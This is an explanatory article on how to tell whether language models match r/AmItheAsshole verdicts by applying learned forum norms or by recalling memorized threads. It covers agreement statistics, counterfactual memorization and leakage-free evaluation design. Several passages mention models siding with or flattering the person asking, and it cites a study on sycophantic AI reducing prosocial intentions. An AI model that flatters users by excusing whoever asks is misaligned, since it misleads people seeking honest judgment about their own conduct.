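# Learned Forum Norms or Remembered Threads: Explaining Why Language Models Agree with "Am I the Asshole" Verdicts

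## The forum, its verdicts and the question about agreement

r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers judge who was at fault. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 to find out whether he had been out of line in an argument with female coworkers about the temperature of their office. By August 2026 it had 24.5 million members. Researchers like the forum for a practical reason: each thread pairs a story about ordinary life with a short label that records how a crowd judged it, and there are a great many threads. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, worked with 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments.

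Researchers also use these pairs to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They show a model each story, ask for a verdict and count how often it matches the forum's. The count is hard to interpret because the models probably trained on text from the forum. A model may match a verdict because it learned how AITA usually judges, or because that thread was in its training data and it memorized the verdict.

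### From post to verdict

A poster tells the story in the first person and asks "Am I the asshole?" (AITA), or "Would I be the asshole?" (WIBTA) if they haven't acted yet. Posts in the data of *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) average 381 words. Readers get only the poster's side of the quarrel, and the poster has an interest in the outcome.

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gives a short example. The poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked the poster to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception. The shop kept it locked up, so customers had to ask an employee for it. The poster told her to do it herself, and asked the forum whether that was wrong.

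Commenters answer with one of five labels. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) spells out their meanings in its instructions to models:

| Label | Stands for | Poster at fault? | Other party at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | Yes | No |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | No | Yes |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Yes | Yes |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | No | No |
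| INFO | Not Enough Info | Undecided | Undecided |

NTA means that the poster is not to blame and that the other party is. If neither is to blame, the verdict should be NAH, which commenters use much less.

Other members then vote on the comments. They upvote the ones they agree with, and the forum reserves downvotes for spam and off-topic remarks, according to *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Eighteen hours after the post goes up, a bot tags it with the label from the highest-scored comment. This visible tag is called "flair". *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) and *The blame game* (2023) describe this procedure, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen also say that the forum's rules make the top comment's verdict the official one.

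Some accounts are less precise. According to Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole*, the bot calculates the most popular judgment, and The Ringer (2020) described a consensus calculated after 24 hours. The confusion may arise because the bot, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, tallies all the comments but then uses only the top comment's label. The more detailed descriptions are more reliable. However, moderators revise the forum's rules, so anyone who builds a dataset should check the voting guide that applied in the months the dataset covers.

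The top comment in the contraception thread was YTA. Its writer thought the refusal looked "more like a cruel power play than a helpful lesson".

### Official verdict, majority and vote split

The official verdict is therefore the label on a single comment. Many people voted for that comment, but its timing probably helped. *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the forum's bot for November 2022 to early April 2023, reports averages of 140 comments per post and 14.5 minutes between a post and its top comment. A comment made that early has most of the 18-hour voting period to collect votes.

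A researcher can instead count the labels in the comments and take the most common one. *The blame game* used flair where a post had it and otherwise the majority among ten top-level comments (direct replies to the post). Another option is to keep the whole vote split. Yudkin and colleagues computed the weighted share of YTA and ESH comments on each post. In their overview of the data, they classed a post as NTA if this share was below one third, YTA if it was above two thirds, and controversial if it was in between.

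These methods can give different verdicts for the same thread. For example, an invented thread has 100 judging comments: 46 NTA, 40 YTA and 14 ESH, with a YTA comment on top. The official verdict is YTA, but the most common label is NTA. Leaving the weights aside, 54 percent of the comments find the poster at fault, which makes the thread controversial by the one-third rule. A model that answers NTA is wrong if scored against the official verdict and right if scored against the most common label.

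Studies also handle the rarer labels differently. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) merges ESH into YTA and NAH into NTA, which reduces the task to whether the poster did wrong. It also treats each comment as a separate judgment, giving 126,716 judgments on 36,163 posts. *The blame game* keeps YTA and NTA posts and discards the rest. In the invented thread, merging the labels shifts the comment count from favouring NTA to favouring YTA.

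The timing of a comment count can also affect its result. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, compared comments from before and after the bot announced the verdict in more than 6,000 threads. Once the verdict was public, users posted fewer judgments and tended to diverge from it. A count made a year later, unlike one made at the eighteenth hour, includes comments from people who had already seen the verdict.

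### How forum text reaches a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict each next word or word fragment from the preceding text. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. The model acquires most of its information about the world in this stage. The pretraining text might include a whole AITA thread, the post without its comments, or a copy from another website. The model could learn the thread's verdict only from text that includes the judgment.

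Developers then train the model further on selected examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and replies the way they want. This stage, called post-training, can shift a model's verdicts without adding any forum text, for instance by making the model gentler with the person who asks.

The training cut-off is the date after which little or no text entered the training data. A model cannot have memorised a thread that did not exist when its training data was collected, so the cut-off is very important for ruling out memorisation.

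It is well documented that Reddit text in general ends up in training data. For years the Pushshift archive let anyone download posts and comments in bulk, and much academic work on AITA relies on it. Reddit restricted access to its data interface in April 2023 and later sold access, announcing agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, included Reddit posts and comments in Dolma, a training corpus it published for others to inspect.

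Such openness is unusual. Most developers do not disclose which of the forum's threads they used, how often each occurred in the training data or whether the comments were included. A licensing agreement shows only that a company could use the forum's text. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried to pick models whose training data ended before their posts began, but not every developer supplied a cut-off date. Evaluators therefore usually have to guess from dates and popularity whether a commercial model was trained on a given thread.

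### How much models agree with the forum

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran one of the larger comparisons. They collected posts from October 2022 to March 2023, dropped the low-scored, deleted and very short ones, and kept 10,826. They gave seven models the full text of each post and the forum's definitions of the five labels, and asked for a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which did so twice because of the cost.

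They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement between two judges and E is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were distributed randomly across the posts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when the judges disagree more than they would by chance.

| Model | Alpha with the forum | Alpha with itself on repeat runs | Share of posts judged NTA |
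|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 75% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.21 | 0.65 | 88.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | 0.89 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.03 | 0.41 | 60.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.71 | 7.6% |

The forum judged 76.4 percent of these posts NTA. No two models agreed more closely with each other than the best model did with Reddit. The closest pair, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison, scored 0.33, and the most distant pair, Claude Haiku and Mistral, scored −0.64. On the contraception post, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 agreed with the forum's verdict of YTA. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison answered NTA, GPT-4 and Mistral answered NAH, and Gemma answered ESH.

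The two worst scores probably have little to do with ethics. Llama 2 answered YTA to 79.2 percent of the posts, too many for a judge that distinguishes between cases. Mistral's answers focused on whether "asshole" was a fair word for anyone in the story, which lowered its alpha because, by the forum's convention, the word only marks who is at fault.

GPT-4's alpha of 0.34 corresponds to raw agreement of near 73 percent. Given the verdict shares of GPT-4 and the forum, two judges would disagree by chance on about 40 percent of posts, and an alpha of 0.34 implies actual disagreement on about 27 percent. It is therefore accurate to say both that GPT-4 agrees with Reddit almost three times in four and that its agreement beyond chance is modest, so an agreement figure is close to useless without its unit. How much a lopsided mix of verdicts can raise raw agreement has to be measured.

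Agreement also depends on which threads go into the sample. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that when more of the seven models chose NTA for a post, a larger share of commenters had chosen it too, and the same held for YTA. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues studied 1,618 real-world dilemmas, each with a spread of human judgments, and found that models reproduced those judgments only where people largely agreed.

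Researchers who keep only clear cases should expect higher agreement than those who take threads as they come. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) kept only posts with at least 70 percent consensus (the share of judging commenters who back the majority verdict). This was reasonable because they wanted to study the effect of gender without ambiguity, but agreement on such posts would be weak evidence of agreement on contested ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used 2,000 posts whose top comment gave the verdict YTA, so a model that excuses everybody would score zero. The same model could show high agreement on clear-cut threads and moderate agreement on a broad sample.

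### Applied or remembered

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. On AITA threads, a model can match the forum's verdict in two ways. It may apply learned norms, which are what it learned from thousands of other threads about what the labels mean, which verdicts are common and which conduct the forum condemns. Or it may use thread recall, which means drawing on having trained on this thread or a copy of it. A model can do both, even on a single post.

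Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose their dates to rule out recall, and they declined to test newer models because the posts had probably entered those models' training data. A current model may well have been trained on the same 10,826 posts, so a higher figure than GPT-4's could come from better judgment, better knowledge of the forum's habits or memory of the posts. With Mistral in mind, they also asked whether the other models had inferred the forum's use of "asshole" from the instructions or were relying on their training data.

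The difference between learned norms and remembered threads matters most to people who bring the model a new conflict. If someone tells a chatbot about last night's argument with a sister, there is no thread to recall, so a score built on recall predicts nothing about the reply. Learned norms would carry over, but they are AITA's norms. Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that Reddit's users are mostly young, skew male and lean liberal or libertarian, so agreement with them may show only that a model has absorbed the outlook of one part of the population. Yudkin and colleagues' findings ease this concern somewhat, since a representative sample of 510 Americans reported dilemmas similar to the forum's.

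An evaluator who treats the agreement score as a measure of moral judgment has to show that the model worked out its verdicts from the stories, and also argue that the forum's verdicts are worth matching. The score cannot establish even the first point, because a remembered verdict raises it as much as one the model worked out.

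## Defining learned norms and thread recall so that they can be measured

Separating remembered verdicts from ones the model worked out would require changing the training data. If developers removed a thread and retrained the model, it would no longer reproduce a remembered verdict, but it would still reach a verdict that followed from the forum's general norms. Researchers who study memorization have turned this thought experiment into a formula. Applying it to AITA requires defining what a model can learn from many threads and what it can retain from a single one.

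### What many threads can teach

Learned norms have three parts: genre conventions, verdict base rates and stock heuristics.

Genre conventions are the forum's habits of telling a story and using its labels. Posters usually introduce people by relation, age and gender. The New Daily (2024) gives the example "I (23F) have been married to my husband (24M) for three years". The template is so regular that *Morality in The Mundane* (2023) found posters' genders with a simple text-matching program, which matched hand labels 94 percent of the time. The conventions for the labels matter more for agreement, because a model that doesn't know them might answer NTA where the forum would say NAH.

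These conventions are hard to remove. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell posts without the forum's language and structure. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from AITA, and only 7.2 percent of the posts never received a yes. Perhaps a first-person account of a quarrel that ends with a question about blame is identifiable as an AITA post whatever its vocabulary. The model may also answer yes too readily. Asking it the same question about posts from other sites would show whether it does.

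Verdict base rates are how often each label occurs. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* counted 1,260,818 comments with a judgment: 57 percent were NTA, 30 percent YTA, 7 percent NAH and 6 percent ESH. Official verdicts can be more lopsided than comments, as they were in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sample. A model can also learn base rates for particular groups. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found that commenters were more likely to fault self-described men than women, so a model could agree with verdicts somewhat more often by using the "M" in the brackets, without weighing anyone's conduct.

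Stock heuristics are short moral rules that commenters apply to many stories, such as "you are not obliged to". *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday situations and social norms, includes 30,000 AITA titles with the opening formula removed, such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account". Anyone who knows the rule that you are not obliged to keep sharing what you pay for can guess NTA from those seven words. *Morality in The Mundane* searched for recurring reasons of this kind by training a classifier to predict the verdict from a comment's wording, extracting the phrases the classifier relied on and grouping similar ones.

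### What one thread can leave behind

Thread recall can also take three forms. A model may remember a thread's wording, its gist, or only its verdict.

Remembered wording is the easiest to test for. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a post and checks whether it continues word for word. A match is not conclusive, however, because some phrases are likely in any post. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might complete with "John Doe" because that placeholder name is common. They compare how likely a continuation is after its real opening with how likely it is, on average, after openings drawn at random from the training data. A memorized continuation should be much more likely after its own opening. In the largest OPT and Llama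 models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier criteria had classified as memorized failed this test. AITA posts are full of common phrases, so an evaluator should count matches on particulars, such as a sum of money or an odd detail about a wedding, but not on phrases like "So, AITA?".

The comparison of probabilities doesn't work as well for verdicts. If a model answers NTA to 75 percent of threads, NTA can be at most 1.33 times as likely on one thread as on average (1 ÷ 0.75). NAH, at 5 percent, could be up to 20 times as likely. Even a high ratio would show only that the model's verdict depends on the story, which is also true of a good judge who has never seen the thread.

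A model has gist memory of a thread if it has stored what happened and how the forum ruled but cannot reproduce the sentences. For example, it might have stored that commenters faulted the poster who wouldn't buy her sister's emergency contraception, and it would still retrieve that verdict if someone reworded the post.

A model may also retain a thread's verdict without its text. In this case, training on the thread made the model more likely to answer YTA to that post, but the model cannot continue the post or supply a missing detail. Completion tests miss this kind of recall, so a model that fails them may still agree with verdicts partly because it remembers them.

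### The counterfactual definition

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization for classifiers, programs that assign a label to each example. For a training example *i*:

memorization of *i* = P(correct label for *i*, after training on everything) − P(correct label for *i*, after training on everything except *i*)

The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce models that answer differently. If models trained on a thread give its verdict 90 percent of the time, and models trained without it do so 30 percent of the time, the thread's score is 0.6. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. Since the formula concerns only the label, it applies even when a model has retained the verdict but not the thread's text.

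Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to language models. They compared it to the distinction in psychology between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. Learned norms resemble semantic memory, and thread recall resembles episodic memory. They measured performance as the share of a document's tokens (words or word fragments) that the model predicts correctly. That measure would suit AITA badly because the verdict is a few tokens in a thread of several hundred, so learning only the verdict would barely raise a model's score. An evaluator should instead measure whether the model gives the forum's verdict when asked.

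In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated that removing one example at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs to get reasonably precise scores. Instead they trained each model on a random subset of the data. Every example is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same set of models can be used to compare results with and without each example. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data for roughly 100 models and missing for the other 300.

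Retraining a commercial chatbot hundreds of times to score AITA threads is impractical, but the definition still specifies what simpler tests should estimate. Feldman proved that the average memorization score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on new examples from the same source. An evaluator can therefore estimate average recall by comparing the model's accuracy on threads it trained on with its accuracy on threads it didn't, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike.

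### Splitting an agreement score

The same idea can be used to divide an agreement score into parts. It takes three versions of a model:

- A0 is the expected agreement on a thread for a model trained without the forum.
- A1 is the expected agreement for a model trained on the forum minus that thread and its copies.
- A2 is the expected agreement for a model trained on the whole forum.

Then

A2 = A0 + (A1 − A0) + (A2 − A1)

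A0 measures general moral knowledge, A1 − A0 measures learned norms and A2 − A1 measures thread recall. The equation is always true because A0 and A1 cancel out, but its terms measure these things only if the model versions differ in nothing but their forum text. The versions need the same post-training and prompt, and the prompt should define the five labels. Otherwise the model trained without the forum will lose points for not knowing what NAH means, and the effect of learned norms will be overestimated.

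In an invented example, an evaluator tests the three versions on 1,000 threads and finds raw agreement of 61, 70 and 72 percent. Of the full model's 720 matches, 610 needed no forum text, training on the rest of the forum added 90, and training on the 1,000 threads themselves added 20.

The 61 points labeled "general moral knowledge" also include lucky guesses and verdicts that the model got right because it tends to side with whoever is asking. The 2 points for recall exclude anything that the model memorized but does not use when it answers.

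A small average can also hide a large effect on a few threads. An average gain of 2 points across 1,000 threads could mean that every thread gained 2 points, or that 40 threads gained 50 points each and the rest gained nothing. Two more invented cases show where the large gains would be. In both, the poster refused to lend a brother money.

| Official verdict | A0 | A1 | A2 | Learned norms | Thread recall |
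|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 80% | 95% | 96% | +15 | +1 |
| YTA | 20% | 5% | 45% | −15 | +40 |

In the NTA thread, the forum's rule about obligations already gives the right answer, so recall can add at most 5 points even if the model remembers the thread perfectly. In the YTA thread, the same rule leads to the wrong answer, so learned norms make a negative contribution and recall can add much more. If an evaluator reports only the average over a sample that is mostly NTA, the contribution of recall will be barely visible.

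The recall term also depends on what else the model trained on. A thread may add a lot to a model that has seen few others but almost nothing to one that has seen the whole forum. Feldman and Zhang's method reduces this dependence by averaging over many random subsets of the data. When each subset holds half the data, their score is close to the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors whose effects overlap. A2 − A1 measures only what the thread adds when the rest of the training data is already included.

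### Where the border blurs

To find A1, an evaluator has to decide what counts as removing a thread, because popular threads exist in many places. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* describes other forums on the site, such as r/BestofRedditorUpdates, where users keep discussing the same stories, and The New Daily notes how easily people repackage them for social media. If the evaluator removes only the original, the model can still learn the verdict from a copy. A1 then stays high, and the evaluator mistakes part of the recall for learned norms.

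Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in news articles. Among about 38,000 articles that had near-duplicates in the training data, those with more duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). A recipe for pork and wonton soup scored 0.58, while a stock-market notice written to a template scored 0.04. On AITA, the most widely copied threads would get the lowest recall scores, although the model has had the most chances to memorize them. A1 therefore has to exclude the copies too. Zhang and colleagues identified duplicates by character-level similarity, which would miss a story retold in different words.

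Independent posts can be almost as alike as copies. The magazine Nautilus reported that Yudkin and colleagues sorted the forum's dilemmas into only 29 types under six themes. This similarity matters for what Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence, the change in performance on one text when another is removed from the training data. For most of the news articles they tested, no single training article had a noticeable influence. The exceptions closely resembled other articles in the training data. The influence was 0.12 between two websites' versions of one report about Pope Benedict, and 0.07 between two differently worded reports of the same hockey game.

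A model has learned a norm if twenty similar threads each push its verdict slightly towards NTA. If most of the push comes from one nearly identical thread, the model is relying on a single remembered precedent, but the effect still counts as a learned norm under A1 − A0 because the precedent is a different thread from the one being judged. An evaluator therefore has to state how similar two threads must be to count as copies. A looser threshold moves points from learned norms to thread recall, while the total stays at 72.

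Rare kinds of conflict cause a deeper problem, because learning the type may require remembering the instance. Feldman's long-tail argument starts from the fact that real data contains a few common types of case and a "long tail" of many rare ones, some of which occur exactly once in the training data. The other examples are often not enough to work out the right label for such a case. Remembering it helps if the type is merely uncommon and will probably turn up again, but not if it will not recur. These two possibilities can't be distinguished from a single example, so a model must memorize both kinds of case to get the best accuracy on new ones. In Feldman's illustration, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible types, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their type, and a learner that fails to fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

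Suppose only one AITA thread is about a divorced couple fighting over a retired guide dog. Removing it from the training data would lower the model's agreement with the verdict on that thread, which counts as thread recall. It might also lower agreement on the next guide-dog dispute, which the model has never seen. In that case, the model would be using the same memory to reproduce an old verdict and to judge a new dispute, and the second use helps the person asking.

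There is good evidence that this happens with images. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32 percent of ImageNet's training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,298 test images whose label depended strongly on a single training image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to check the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, treats that work as confirmation but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that models can combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases.

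AITA is a harder case than labelled photographs because each official verdict is the label on a single comment, which makes the verdicts noisy. Feldman's theory suggests that when a type of conflict is common, memorizing one odd verdict is unnecessary and may do harm, because the model can infer the usual verdict from the other threads. For example, remembering that one poster out of hundreds was YTA for not lending money probably won't help the next person who asks, but remembering the only guide-dog thread may help.

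### What each explanation predicts

Evaluators can't retrain most models, so they look for situations in which learned norms and thread recall would lead to different results. One such situation is an unexpected verdict, which a norm-only predictor rated unlikely for the thread. A norm-only predictor is a classifier trained on AITA threads and tested on ones it hasn't seen. The table gives the prediction for a model whose agreement beyond A0 comes entirely from one source.

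| Test | Learned norms | Thread recall | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threads, posted after the training cut-off | Agreement about as high as on similar older threads | Agreement falls | No |
| Restyled posts with the same facts | Agreement falls if the model relied on the forum's style | Agreement falls if the model remembered wording, and holds if it remembered the gist | **Yes: a fall fits both** |
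| Changed facts in the same style | The verdict changes when a decisive fact does | The original verdict persists | No |
| Unexpected verdicts | Low agreement | High agreement on threads in the training data | No |
| Popular threads | No higher than on obscure threads with similar verdicts and consensus | Higher, because there are more copies | No, if the threads are matched |
| Vote splits | Answers follow the label that such stories usually get | Answers follow the verdict in the remembered text | **Often**, unless the official verdict is unusual for such stories |
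| High consensus | Higher agreement | Higher agreement | **Yes** |

Higher agreement on threads with high consensus is the pattern most likely to mislead, because both learned norms and recall predict it. Clear cases are easier to judge, and a thread in which nearly everyone wrote NTA also repeats its verdict many times in the training text. Russo and colleagues' data show that the pattern can occur without recall. Their posts dated from July to December 2024, after the cut-off of the GPT models they tested, and the models were given only retellings. When commenters were evenly divided, the share of a GPT model's answers that found the conduct acceptable differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points.

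The same study limits what we can infer from vote splits. On the most contested posts, even the best models often settled on one answer, usually that the conduct was acceptable. The GPT models had no thread to remember, so certainty about a divisive post is not enough to show that a model remembers the verdict. A remembered thread might also produce divided answers, if the training text included all the comments.

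Results from restyled posts are ambiguous for a similar reason. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on posts from January to March 2025, a period chosen to reduce overlap with training data. Small edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, no more than the 8.3 percent that changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's language, changed 24.3 percent. If the models had not trained on these posts, the changes came from their sensitivity to how a story is told, so a similar rate of change on older threads would be poor evidence of recall. Only 8.9 percent of verdicts that originally blamed the other party changed across all the edits and retellings, so a sample full of NTA threads will look stable whatever the cause.

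Popular threads need to be matched by verdict with the threads they are compared to. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found that NTA posts typically get higher scores than YTA posts, so a sample of popular threads probably contains more of the verdict that a model would guess anyway. This tendency to guess NTA also affects tests that change the facts of a thread. If a model still answers NTA after the poster's conduct is made much worse, it may remember the original thread, or it may answer NTA to most posts. The test is more informative when the original verdict was YTA and the new facts clear the poster, because a model that guesses the usual verdict would then answer NTA, while one that remembers the thread would still answer YTA.

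## Measuring how much agreement base rates and common heuristics explain

A program that answered NTA to every AITA thread would agree with the forum most of the time. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, worked with about 364,000 verdicts from the forum's comments, of which 254,000 were NTA and 110,000 were YTA. Always answering NTA would match 70 percent of them. A language model that matched 74 percent would be only 4 points above this baseline, and rules of thumb that use only thread titles may account for some of those 4 points. Evaluators should measure how much base rates and common heuristics contribute to a model's score before looking for recall in the rest.

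### How the base rate depends on the sample

The share of NTA verdicts depends on whether the researcher counts posts or comments. Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) counted both in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, and found a larger share of verdicts in the poster's favour among posts. We should expect this, because each post gets only the label that wins its thread. If 65 percent of commenters write NTA, the other 35 percent are included in a count of comments but not in a count of official verdicts.

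How a dataset was filtered also affects its base rates. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) tallied every judgment on 32,766 stories from late 2018 and early 2019. *‘Am I the Bad One’?* (Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel, 2022) started with about 175,000 posts from 2020 and 2021 and kept 110,000 after removing low-scoring posts and some others. NTA posts tend to score higher, so removing low-scoring posts probably raised the NTA share. *SocialGaze* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) kept only posts on which more than 70 percent of the judgments agreed.

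| Source | What the figure counts | Share in the poster's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Single judgments, without INFO | 65% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Comments | 66% |
| Plepi and colleagues | Comments, NTA and YTA only | 70% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | Posts | 75% |
| Alhassan and colleagues | Posts, after cleaning | 78% |
| Vijjini and colleagues | Posts with over 70% consensus | 84% |

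"In the poster's favour" means NTA or NAH in every row except Plepi and colleagues'. Merging these labels raises the base rate. In Alhassan and colleagues' data, 71 percent of posts were NTA, 17 percent YTA, 7 percent NAH and 4 percent ESH, so a constant NTA answer matches 71 percent of the four-label verdicts but 78 percent of the merged ones. Many studies also drop INFO, including *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* and Sharma and colleagues' study. The relevant base rate is the one in the evaluator's own sample after all filtering and merging.

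### Kappa and balanced accuracy

In an invented sample of 1,000 threads, the forum's verdict is NTA in 70 percent of cases and the model's is NTA in 85 percent. The two verdicts match in 74 percent.

| | Model: NTA | Model: YTA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: NTA | 645 | 55 | 700 |
| Forum: YTA | 205 | 95 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their own mix of verdicts. Here both would say NTA on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5 percent of threads and both would say YTA on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 percent, which makes 64 percent in all. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the model covers:

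kappa = (0.74 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0.28

Krippendorff's alpha, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, pools the two judges' verdicts before computing chance agreement and gives 0.25 for the same table. The two statistics are close, but an evaluator shouldn't compare one model's kappa with another's alpha.

Balanced accuracy averages the model's hit rates on the two labels. The model matches 645 of the 700 NTA threads (92 percent) and 95 of the 300 YTA threads (32 percent), so its balanced accuracy is 62 percent. The program that always answers NTA has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent and a kappa of 0.

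The hit rate is the most informative number in the example. The model blamed the poster in only 32 percent of the cases where the forum did, and the raw agreement of 74 percent does not show this.

Balanced accuracy also makes samples easier to compare. Suppose the model's two hit rates stay the same but the mix of threads changes. Its raw agreement would be 82 percent on a sample that is 84 percent NTA and 62 percent on an evenly split one. Balanced accuracy would be 62 percent on both, while kappa would differ slightly, at 0.27 on the first and 0.24 on the second. However, balanced accuracy is noisier when one label is rare. If only 16 of 100 threads are YTA, one more hit among them raises balanced accuracy by 3 points. It is best to report the hit rate and number of threads for each label.

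Neither statistic shows whether the model caught the 95 YTA threads through learned norms or recall.

### Building a norm-only predictor

Correcting the agreement score for chance removes the effect of the base rate but not the effect of heuristics. To estimate what heuristics contribute, an evaluator can train a norm-only predictor on some AITA threads and test it on others. Its score shows how much agreement is possible from knowing the forum's habits, without having seen the test threads before. This works only if the training data contains no information about the test threads.

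The first precaution is to split the data by thread. Plepi and colleagues show how much this matters, although they were studying something else. They trained five models to predict how a particular commenter would judge a post from the post's title and some information about the commenter. When they split the verdicts at random, so that comments on the same thread could appear in both the training and test data, the models reached 84 to 86 percent accuracy. When they kept all the verdicts on a thread together, accuracy fell to between 67 and 70 percent, below the 71 percent that always answering NTA would have scored. Splitting by commenter instead of at random made little difference to four of the five models.

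So training on other people's verdicts on a thread raised these models' scores by 14 to 20 points. This is thread recall on a small scale, and it would have looked like knowledge of social norms if the researchers had reported only the random split. A chatbot's gain from recall could be much smaller, because Plepi and colleagues trained their models directly on titles paired with verdicts, for ten passes through the data.

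Splitting by thread doesn't help if copies of a story end up in both the training and test sets. The posts in Plepi and colleagues' data came already grouped using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An evaluator can use embeddings to find the closest training thread for each test thread, read the closest pairs and remove the copies. This should also catch some retellings that share few words with the original.

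Edits are a less obvious leak, because posters can change their text after the comments arrive and some of them report the outcome. A post that ends with "Edit: OK, I was wrong, I've apologised" reveals its verdict. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues searched 5,000 posts for wording associated with the verdict. The word "edit" occurred in 869 of them, and the forum had faulted the poster in 35 percent of those, compared with about 25 percent of posts overall. Some of these posters may have been conceding and others defending themselves against criticism, but either way the word carries information that the first readers didn't have.

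Lourie and colleagues avoided the problem by recovering each post's original text from the copy that a forum bot saves in the comments. They discarded posts for which they couldn't find a copy. Cutting everything after the word "edit" is simpler but misses unmarked changes. Dropping all edited posts would remove too many YTA threads if edited posts get that verdict as often as posts containing the word "edit" do. Whichever method the evaluator chooses, the language model must get the same cleaned text as the predictor, or its input will contain verdicts that the predictor's doesn't.

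The evaluator can then train several versions of the predictor and compare them:

- A title-only version sees "AITA for not lending my brother money?" and nothing else. It measures what stock heuristics can do with a one-line summary.
- A topic-only version sees a label such as "family" or "money". *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* found that a pair of topics describes most posts better than a single one, so the predictor should get both. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses the same set of 47 topics and gives the example of a quarrel over the words "fat" and "twig", with food as its first topic and friends as its second.
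- A full-text version sees the whole post, including details that can overturn the heuristic, such as the brother having paid the poster's rent for a year.

If the full-text version does no better than the title-only one, the predictor has probably learned little from the details. Plepi and colleagues found something similar in preliminary experiments. Using the full post gave slightly higher accuracy than using the title, but a lower F1, a measure that accounts for both labels.

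Lourie and colleagues made two other choices worth copying. They trained on the full vote split as well as the winning label, which improved predictions for RoBERTa, the better of the two language models they tried. They also calibrated the predictor, using a separate set of threads to adjust its probabilities to match the observed votes more closely. An evaluator needs accurate probabilities to judge whether a verdict is unexpected, and many classifiers are overconfident.

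### What earlier classifiers achieved

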